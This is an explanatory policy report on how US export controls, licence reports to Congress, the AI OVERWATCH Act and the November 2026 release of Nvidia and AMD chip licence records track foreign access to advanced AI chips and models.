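# Reporting and disclosure of foreign access to advanced AI capabilities

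## How foreign actors reach advanced AI, and who could report it

Advanced artificial intelligence can cross borders as chips, as model weights or as online access. Developers train frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that let whoever holds them run it. Most users handle neither chips nor weights and instead reach a model over the internet, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A carmaker in Shenzhen, a ministry in Abu Dhabi and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco can all reach much the same technology, but they will leave very different records.

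Governments want those records for more than one reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warned that foreign actors could use American computing power to develop weapons and run cyber-espionage. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, also worries about China, but wants the United States to supply more computing power to partner countries, under safeguards, so that they stay aligned with the United States. Her policy requires records as much as a more restrictive one does, if only to check that the safeguards hold. US firms supply most of the controlled chips and many of the leading models, so most of the relevant law is American.

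### Export licences, BIS and the two lists

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides on licences for items with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS this authority, and the Export Administration Regulations contain its detailed rules. A company may also need a licence to move an item from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to transfer it to someone else within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer).

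Whether an export of advanced chips needs a US licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are delivered. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the requirement applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore subject to the same requirement as its parent. A shipping record that lists only "Singapore" omits the location of the parent's headquarters, which triggered the requirement.

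Under the policy in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them. Approval comes with conditions, so someone who knows only that BIS approved a sale knows little about its terms. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States, and requires the recipient to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

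Two lists of foreign companies come up constantly. The Entity List, kept by BIS, names foreign parties to whom exports need special permission. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies that it considers Chinese military companies. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself stop a chip sale. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that BIS cleared Tencent to buy 150,000 chips, although Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon also changes the list. It added three other large Chinese companies in February 2026, withdrew them, and relisted them by June, so a report that gives a buyer's status without a date can mislead.

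### What changes hands, and who has the record

**Chips shipped abroad.** Here a physical object moves from a supplier to a customer, often by way of a server maker and a distributor. The supplier has the invoices and shipping papers. BIS has an application file if the sale needed a licence. Where it did not, BIS may have no file at all, though a rule in force since 19 November 2026 fills a small part of that gap. Suppliers who ship without a licence to US-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil must now report to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify:

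- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the computing power, quantity and date

This covers only a small part of trade, but it shows that BIS thinks a supplier can name the end user and the parent company within about a month of a sale.

Suppliers' records become less reliable after delivery, because the buyer can resell the chips or truck them across a border while the papers still show the original address. BIS can order an end-use check, an official visit or inquiry to confirm who has an item and what they do with it. Host countries could also hold useful records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access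 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

**Computing power rented remotely.** A customer sends data and code to someone else's data centre and gets results back, which may include the weights of a finished model. For years BIS advised that this service fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. As a result, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the November 2026 rule a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice and doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it.

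Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives a company from China or another restricted country more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. By a TechCrunch estimate that The Vanguard USA reported, that equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. (The rule's own text speaks of "super intelligence" chips. A recent executive order has US agencies write that phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", and it implies nothing about how capable the system is.)

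The data-centre operator has the best record of a rental, including the contract, the bills and the usage data, but it may know only its direct customer. Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), points out that the rule also covers a customer in an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company, and that company's name may not appear in the operator's accounts.

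When foreign actors use a model through an app or API, the developer, or a cloud company that resells the model, has account details, payment data and perhaps logs of use. These records may not identify the user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* stresses that users can falsify their location and hide who they are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. The company could not distinguish them from US citizens and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), switched the models off worldwide.

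A model's answers can themselves be sensitive. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to trick their safeguards, and every model gave information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled military data. This is a proof of concept, because nobody built the items to check the answers, but it supports the argument in Just Security that a company which deploys such a model may already be an exporter in law. The agencies have issued no authoritative guidance on this. Egan adds that a customer can train a rival model on the answers, a method known as distillation, using a fraction of the original computing power. An account record would show a heavy user but might not reveal that the user was training a rival model.

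**Weights transferred to a known party.** A developer might send its weights to a cloud company that will run the model in another country. The sender knows the recipient, so a record is at least possible. The US government came close to creating one in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule placed a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule removed the classification for weights altogether. This also ended the prospect of a dedicated licence file. Theft is even harder to record, because the victim may not know that it happened.

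**Foreign staff.** US export law broadly defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, or any organisation not set up under US law. If an employer in California shows controlled technology to such a person, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export", even though the technology stays in the US. Staff may also use internal models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. The employer holds the personnel files, the access permissions and any logs it kept. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use to screen staff and log what they open. These plans are internal documents, so an outsider would have to ask to see one.

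**Access granted to foreign governments.** This access begins as a promise. Egan describes a May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The two governments hold the text, the companies hold the contracts that follow, and BIS holds any later licence applications. The number of chips approved can differ from the number promised. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* quotes a letter from Representative Gregory Meeks saying that the Commerce Department approved tens of thousands of chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia together six months after the agreement was announced.

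### Receiving, training with and being able to access

People use "access" for all of the above, which causes much confusion. It helps to distinguish between saying that a company *received* chips, that it *trained a model with* chips, and that it *can access* chips or a model.

Counting the chips a company has received requires delivery records, because a licence approval is evidence only that the company may receive them. In licence records that a House committee released in November 2026, Chinese firms sought 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,000, but Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that nobody could say how many had shipped.

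BIS measures processing power as a rate, and its licence threshold applies to that rate, regardless of how long the chips are used. If one Chinese firm rents 750 chips for a day and another rents the same chips for ninety days, both rentals score the same on the BIS measure. But the first uses 18,000 chip-hours (750 × 24) and the second uses 1,620,000, which allows ninety times as much training. A record of training would therefore need to include chip-hours. It would also need to name the company that ends up with the model, since the firm paying for the chips may be working for someone else.

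The ability to access advanced AI sets an upper limit on how much an actor can use it. An engineer with a login has this ability even if they never open the model, as does a customer whose reserved cluster stands idle or a government that hasn't exercised its right to buy chips. It is sensible to measure this ability by counting accounts or contracts and recording the most that each one permits. These figures matter for security because someone could use the access tomorrow, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used it.

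Mixing the measures leads to both undercounting and double counting. If a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, a table of chip deliveries doesn't count those chips under China, even though the company can send the finished weights home as a file. A report that adds Malaysian deliveries to Chinese rentals counts the same chips twice.

### From company to agency, Congress and the public

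Nearly all of this information starts with companies. They must file some of it, such as licence applications and the new monthly reports, but only have to keep a larger share on record. Suppliers to foreign data centres must collect evidence of how the data centres check their customers and be able to produce it, but BIS officials normally see it only if they ask. BIS can do the most with the information it gets, and can act quickly. It can refuse a licence, attach conditions, order an end-use check, add a buyer to the Entity List, or tell a single company in writing that a particular sale now needs permission.

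By law, BIS must report each year to two congressional committees on certain licence applications and end-use checks that involve listed foreign companies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, lawmakers could already request all of this information, so the annual report saves them from having to ask. Lawmakers still make their own requests. In December 2025, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren requested every H200 licence application for Chinese companies, and notice of each approval within 48 hours, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

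How Congress can use such information depends on when it arrives. After a yearly report, members can hold hearings, change the law or adjust the agency's budget, but by then the chips may have been running for months. Notice before a sale would be more useful if Congress had a ready way to stop the sale. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would provide one, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) explained.

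The public mostly learns what the other two choose to pass on. A committee can publish, as House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast did in November 2026 under powers in the Export Control Reform Act. Companies can also report directly to the public, usually for the benefit of investors. For example, Business Today reported that Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026. That figure is good evidence that chips were sold, but it doesn't show who bought them. If the buyers were named, researchers could trace their parent companies and check the buyers against both lists, and lenders could see which data centres carry legal risk. The names would also interest Nvidia's competitors and the Chinese government.

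### Openly downloadable weights

Every link in that chain depends on someone at the start knowing who the recipient is, and with open weights, often no one does. The developer posts the files on a public site, where anyone may download them, modify them and run them on their own machines. The site may log accounts, network addresses and total downloads, but the total is a poor guide to the number of recipients, because one user may download the files fifty times and another may share a single download with a whole company. Others repost the weights elsewhere, sometimes altered and under a new name. A copy running on private hardware need not send any data back to the developer.

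Requiring more detailed reports would not reveal which foreign companies and governments hold an open model's weights. The January 2025 control on weights did not cover open models. A developer could report what it released, when, on what terms and how the model performed in safety tests. A cloud company that runs an open model for paying customers could report those customers, since they have accounts. But any list of foreign holders of the weights would be guesswork, and a short list would not be evidence that there are few.

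## What the US government must report to Congress about export licences

BIS has an internal list of who is meant to receive licensed exports, because every licence application names a supplier, an item and an intended recipient. A committee's chair or its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) can ask to see the files, as Akin Gump explains. BIS must also send Congress two annual reports. One is a general account of the agency's year. The other, which Congress created in 2025, covers individual licences, but only for certain foreign companies.

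### The licence-by-licence report

The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), Public Law 119-34, requires the newer report. President Trump signed it on 19 August 2025. Representatives Ronny Jackson, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the bill after an earlier version did not become law. According to Steptoe's *Trump Signs Bipartisan Export Control Transparency Law* (2025), the senators behind the companion bill, Jim Banks and Mark Warner, complained that BIS said too little about which licences it approved and why.

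The Secretary of Commerce had a year to submit the first report and must submit another at least once a year after that. Each report covers the previous twelve months and goes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee.

The first report was due by 19 August 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS delivered it. No news coverage of its delivery has surfaced, but that is weak evidence that it wasn't delivered. Congress exempted everything in the report except the overall statistics from public disclosure, and neither committee has to announce that it has received a report.

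The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be able to excuse late reports by citing a lack of funds, because the duty is "subject to the availability of appropriations" and the Act itself provides no money. In July 2024, BIS said in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* that its staff extracted licence data largely by hand from an electronic system that dates mainly from 2006, then checked the results for errors. The agency said it needed more funding to modernise the system. It is not publicly known whether BIS has ever relied on the funding clause.

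For each licence application, Public Law 119-34 requires:

- the applicant's name
- a brief description of the item, including its Export Control Classification Number (a code for the type of controlled item) and the reason for the control
- the end user's name and location
- an estimate of the value
- the decision
- the date of submission

The report to Congress gives names and covers licence refusals as well as approvals. It also covers "releases", the term in export law for letting someone see or use controlled technology, so it isn't limited to physical goods.

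The list leaves out four details that matter for AI chips: the quantity, the licence conditions, the buyer's ultimate parent and the date of the decision. A committee could try to work out the quantity from the value, but it would need to know the model and the price, and a "brief description" may give neither. The value is also a forecast. BIS explained in 2024 that a licence generally lasts four years, that exporters estimate in good faith what they will ship over that time, and that many never use the full amount. A billion-dollar approval could therefore lead to anything from no chips to a billion dollars' worth reaching China.

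The report must give the date, location and result of each end-use check that relates to the companies it covers. But the Act doesn't require BIS to name the company it checked or link the check to a licence, so a committee might learn that a check in Shenzhen had an unfavourable result without learning which company was checked.

The aggregate statistics cover the same applications as the individual entries, not everything BIS handles. They are the only part the public could see, although the Act doesn't require BIS to publish them.

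Finally, the Secretary must leave out anything that may jeopardise an ongoing investigation. This is reasonable, because a leak could warn a smuggler. But BIS doesn't have to say how many entries it has removed, or add them to a later report once the investigation is over. The committees therefore can't tell whether a report is complete, and the missing entries are likely to involve the companies that interest them most.

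### Which licences the report misses

The definition of a "covered entity" is the bigger limitation. The report includes an application only if the recipient is located in an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5) and is on either BIS's Entity List or its Military End-User List, which names foreign companies that the agency considers military end users. Being on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list doesn't meet the listing requirement.

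| Recipient | In an arms-embargoed country? | On either BIS list? | In the annual report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu, in China | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore | No | Makes no difference | No |
| A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese firm | No | Makes no difference | No |
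| A data centre in the United Arab Emirates | No | Makes no difference | No |

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pass the first test. They pass the second only if BIS has put them on one of its own lists. Business Today and Outlook India identify all three by their place on the Pentagon's list, which does not count. If BIS has not listed them, the report will omit their applications, including approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, or 268,000 in all. It will also omit Alibaba's request for roughly 950,000 chips, which would help readers judge how strict BIS is being.

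The Singapore subsidiary fails the first test because Singapore isn't under a US arms embargo. The report would omit its licences even if BIS put the subsidiary itself on the Entity List. This is odd, because the subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips on account of its Chinese ownership.

The same gap affects overseas data centres. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an operator can need a licence to start using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Applications under the rule contain some of the best evidence about Chinese use of rented computing power, but the report wouldn't include those from operators in Malaysia. Nor would it include licences for the large chip purchases that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have planned.

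BIS reported that only 16 per cent of licence applications for China in 2023 involved a party on the Entity List. A report using this definition would therefore have left out roughly 84 per cent of that year's applications for China, minus any that involved companies on the Military End-User List but not the Entity List.

The definition makes more sense as a response to an older controversy, which for several years was over why BIS kept approving sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both of which are on the Entity List. But since October 2022 the controls on advanced AI chips have applied to China as a whole, whether or not the buyer is on a list. A law that uses the lists to decide what to report will miss much of the trade covered by those newer controls.

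### What the general annual report contains

The Bureau of Industry and Security's other report, the *Annual Report to Congress*, is public. The Export Control Reform Act sets out the subjects it must cover, and the fiscal 2025 edition addresses them one by one, often in a paragraph or two.

According to the report, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average, against a statutory benchmark of 90. The report doesn't break down the total by country, item or outcome, so readers can't tell how many applications were for AI chips, how many were for China, or what share BIS approved.

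The report gives slightly more detail about end-use checks. BIS completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all after shipment (1,786, compared with 54 before). Export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. But the report doesn't give a figure for any single country or the number of checks that found a problem. The published numbers therefore don't show whether BIS inspected all, some or none of the large AI data centres in Malaysia.

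The statutory "summary of approved license applications to proscribed persons" should be the most useful part, but it is only three sentences long. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei. In the second to fourth quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

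This compares a four-year presidency with nine months, but the annual rate still fell steeply, from about 525 licences to about 21. The report doesn't give the number of applications BIS received in either period, so the cause is unclear. BIS may have become much stricter, or exporters may have stopped applying because they expected a refusal. The report also doesn't give the items or their value. If the quarters are calendar quarters, as they seem to be elsewhere in the report, neither figure covers the first ten weeks of Trump's second term.

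The number 16 is also a poor guide to chip sales to China, because it covers only companies on the Entity List. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 chips for Chinese firms. Someone who read only the annual report would probably have guessed that sensitive exports to China had nearly stopped.

The choice of what to include also looks political. The opening pages list the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, but don't mention that the administration said a few months later that it would allow the sales (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). None of the appendices covers licences, though they give plenty of detail about rules, penalties and boycotts, such as the 25 hours of community service that one defendant received in a case about toxins and chemicals for China.

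BIS has shown that it can publish more than this. The July 2024 release began with a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee for data on Entity List companies in China, and BIS then put the totals online with its own commentary. Between 2018 and 2023, it and its partner agencies reviewed 3,934 applications:

| Outcome | Applications | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,641 | about $335 billion |
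| Denied, revoked or returned without action | 1,293 | $545 billion |

Figures for both outcomes let readers check claims about how strict BIS was, though the answer depends on the measure. BIS turned away 33 per cent of applications to supply blacklisted companies, but these made up 62 per cent of the total value (545 ÷ 880). A critic could fairly cite the two-thirds of applications that BIS approved, and a defender the value of those it turned away.

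The commentary from BIS is also useful, although the agency obviously had an interest in making its record look good. BIS explained that exporters can read the licensing policy for each listed company in advance, so they tend to apply when they expect approval, and that a 2020 rule on Huawei brought foreign-made consumer goods into the system for the first time. Approvals for Huawei included exercise equipment, office furniture and touchpad sensors. A licence could even cover items that Huawei would never receive, such as test equipment in another company's factory. All of this inflated the totals, and 2021 alone accounts for $222 billion of the $335 billion in approvals.

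The 2024 release didn't identify individual applicants or list every item, and its coverage ended two years before BIS began approving H200 sales. It is still a much better public record than three sentences. It suggests that BIS could publish approvals, refusals and values each year without revealing any company's business, though judging by BIS's complaints about the old computer system, this would probably take a fair amount of staff time.

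### Notice before a sale

A licence that BIS approved in September 2025 might not appear in an annual report until August 2026. Representative Brian Mast's bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would instead require BIS to notify the same two committees at least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced data-centre chips to China or another "country of concern".

As Mast introduced it in December 2025, the bill would give the committees a copy of the application, with the quantity, the chips' technical specifications, the end user and all the licence conditions. BIS would also have to certify that enforceable safeguards prevent the buyer from helping a foreign military, that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips, and that it won't erode the US lead in computing power. BIS would have to attach the analysis behind each certification.

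The notices would also cover buyers that the annual report misses. The bill applies to any company located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, whether or not the company is on a list. The notices would therefore cover Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the Singapore subsidiary.

Advance notices would, however, leave out some of what the annual report covers. BIS would send a notice only when it planned to approve a sale, so the committees wouldn't learn about refusals. They wouldn't get the results of end-use checks either. The bill could also reduce what BIS knows, because it would let "trusted" US companies send chips to data centres in most other countries without a licence, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. Those companies would have to undergo annual audits or attest to their compliance, but BIS would no longer have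 a licence file for each export.

Mast's version would also let Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days, with special procedures to speed it through. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Khawam points out that Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and that members have introduced about 300 resolutions, none of which has blocked a sale. He thinks the procedure is still worth having because the administration has to use political capital on every controversial sale and the public gets a chance to argue about it. I think he is only partly right, because the public can argue about a sale only if someone on the committees discloses the notice.

 

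The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Representative Darrell Issa, who voted "present", said that Congress "is not a good regulator" and that its review could hold up chip production. He suggested moving the review to the start of the application process.

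Issa has a point about delay. If a licence takes BIS's average of 62 days, another 30 at the end would lengthen the process by about half. But if the committees reviewed the application at the start, BIS wouldn't yet have settled the conditions or done the analysis, so they would have much less to review. A compromise would be to send them the application when it arrives and the proposed conditions later, with a shorter wait at the end.

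The bill has since changed and may no longer let Congress block a sale. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the Senate version that Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren and others, keeps the 30-day wait and extends the notice period to 60 days in summer. But its waiting-period clause omits the joint resolution included in the same clause of Mast's bill. In July the Senate added a version to its annual defence bill. According to the summary in Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Commerce Department must certify certain facts to Congress before it approves a licence. The summary mentions neither a notice period nor a blocking vote.

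By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The House's defence bill had no comparable provisions, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added language on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported that Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, had agreed to include it in the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass that package, as they have every year for half a century. Her sources said that the bill had changed little in the negotiations, but it is unclear from her account whether the 30-day notice is still in it.

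The committees might not receive many notices at first, because the bill would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 there.

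## Commercial confidentiality and the November 2026 release of chip licence records

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act makes BIS's licence files confidential. Members of Congress can read them, but a member who thinks BIS approved a bad sale has to win a committee vote before the committee can name the buyer in public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held such a vote on 19 November 2026 and released records of applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell AI chips to Chinese companies.

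### What the law keeps secret, and who can release it

According to the official text on govinfo, officials may generally withhold information obtained under the Act "only to the extent permitted by statute". However, they must withhold information obtained in connection with licence applications, recordkeeping and reporting requirements, enforcement, and other operations under the Act. Suppliers' new monthly reports to BIS are therefore confidential too.

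The clause also invokes a Freedom of Information Act exemption for records that another statute protects, so a journalist can't get a licence file by requesting it. In the Lessner case, which Justia reproduces, a requester argued that an earlier version of the clause didn't qualify for that exemption. The current text cites the exemption directly, which leaves little room for that argument. The clause restricts the government but doesn't stop Nvidia from publishing its own application.

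The Secretary of Commerce can release a file after determining that release is in the national interest. Commerce must also give files to a committee's chair or ranking member on request. The committee must protect confidential material unless the full committee finds that the national interest requires disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. In November 2026 a House committee found that withholding the records was "contrary to the national interest", as the conservative site RedState reported in *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026).

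Before releasing records, the Secretary therefore has to find that release would do some good, while a committee has to find that secrecy would do some harm. Both tests leave a lot to judgement, and the difference in wording probably matters less than who applies them. A Secretary who publishes a licence file invites criticism of the department's own decision, whereas a committee has less to lose, especially when the opposing party runs the department.

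The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) credits the release to Mast's own powers, but Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that committee members voted for it that day. Because release requires a vote, the minority party can read the files but can't publish them without help from the majority. The minority had that help in October 2021, when the Democratic-controlled committee voted to let its senior Republican, Michael McCaul, release six months of licensing data on Huawei and SMIC, according to Malay Mail's *Huawei, SMIC received billions worth of US tech over six months* (2021).

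### Why keep licence files confidential?

The oldest reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. In an opinion on an earlier version of the clause, the Justice Department concluded that Congress meant to keep confidential trade information from the public, not from other federal agencies. Nvidia would want this protection because AMD could learn from an application who Nvidia's customers are and how many chips each one wants. Anyone who has both the quantity and the value can also estimate the price.

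A Chinese customer may not want its rivals or its own government to know how much computing power it plans to buy. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Beijing was promoting Chinese chips and allowed few purchases of the H200. If an American committee publishes a company's request for hundreds of thousands of US chips, the company could come under pressure at home, and next time it might buy through an intermediary that BIS finds harder to trace.

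These harms shrink with time, and the government can limit them by removing prices from the records. Secrecy also protects companies less than it seems to, because buyers' names leak. Reuters' sources identified Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as approved buyers in May 2026, as Shepardson and Freifeld recalled in July. But a delay doesn't remove every harm, because a large request that BIS hasn't granted could reveal a company's plans for years.

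Confidentiality may also make applicants more candid. BIS wants to know about every company involved in a sale and any doubts the seller has, and a seller that expects its answers to be published will have lawyers trim them. The November records give this argument mixed support. Nvidia named the companies that might install its chips, including some that later proved embarrassing. But every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion "low", so secrecy doesn't seem to have made them frank about risk. BIS can also require specific facts, such as the installer's name, whether or not it plans to publish them, but it is much harder to require a frank opinion.

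The risk of warning smugglers is a strong reason to withhold particular entries temporarily, but a weaker reason to withhold all entries permanently.

In 2021, Commerce mainly objected that people would misread the data. It warned that an "arbitrary snapshot" would politicise licensing, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*. The documents showed 113 approved licences for Huawei, worth $61 billion, and 188 for SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Of these, 80 of the Huawei licences and 121 of the SMIC licences were for non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because of the buyer. Commerce added that exporters use only about half of all licences.

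The later debate showed that Commerce had a point. In ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023), McCaul says the six-month snapshot showed that BIS declined less than 1 per cent of licences. Yet BIS had approved only 69 per cent of the requests to supply Huawei. Both figures can be right if BIS returned most of the remaining requests without a decision or had not yet decided on them, but someone who heard only McCaul's figure would think BIS approved almost everything.

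McCaul called for a "full accounting" and a duty to report to the public, which would at least stop politicians from choosing which period the data cover. Publishing more data is the better response to the risk of misreading, provided that the data include refusals, returned applications and some indication of how sensitive the goods are. Without a regular report, Congress continued to publish in batches. As chairman, McCaul released another set covering more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*.

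### The November 2026 records

The committee posted two documents and called them the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. BIS's tables cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 to 11 May 2026, so the latest data were six months old at release.

BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips requested, across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT gives the fullest breakdown, in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026):

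| Status on 11 May 2026 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 21 |
| Still under review | 23 |
| Returned without action | 9 |
| Denied | 1 |
| Total | 54 |

The approval rate depends heavily on what one counts. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested and 39 per cent of the applications (21 of 54), but 68 per cent of the 31 applications it had finished with. It denied only one application but returned nine others, some of them very large, so counting only denials makes it look too lenient.

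Most accounts also wrongly describe about a third of the 3.4 million chips as being for China. iXBT reports that Nvidia sought to send more than 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The totals include these chips because the buyers have Chinese parent companies. BIS returned all five applications, possibly because the January 2026 policy of case-by-case review applies only to end users in China and Macau, as the Federal Register notice states. iXBT, however, attributes the decision to fears that Chinese companies would use foreign sites to get around the controls. If all the approved chips were for buyers in China, BIS approved nearly 38 per cent of the chips requested for China, rather than 25 per cent.

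News reports of the tables name many of the buyers. The largest approvals appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and in Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Combining each company with its subsidiaries gives:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
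| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none reported | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none reported | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | none reported | 4,000 |

AMD's four approvals cover 300,000 chips, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia. Nvidia's total could be slightly lower, because Mathur also mentions a third company, Semsotai USA, but doesn't say how many chips, if any, BIS approved for it.

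### What the names revealed

Seven of these approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. This suggests that BIS, or the companies in discussion with BIS, had settled on a ceiling for each supplier's sales to each buyer. If so, a buyer could double its allowance by going to both suppliers. Tencent and ByteDance each did this, and AMD's licences named their subsidiaries, Oriental Power Holdings for Tencent and Beijing Zitiao Network Technology for ByteDance. Someone who didn't know who owned these subsidiaries would have attributed only half of the chips to each group. The total of 879,868 would not have shown the repeated 75,000 figure or which buyers used both suppliers.

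The names also let people compare the buyers with the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China.

His figure needs two corrections. The records cover approvals, not shipments. Also, only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales, because the Pentagon didn't relist the other three companies until June, after the tables end. Tencent's 150,000 chips were 17 per cent of the total, which is the fairer measure of the sales BIS approved to companies that the Pentagon had already designated. McGuire's question about whether Commerce had done a serious security review, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S.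 approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, remains open. Tencent had been on the list for about a year, and the brief listing of the other three in February was some warning of the Pentagon's view.

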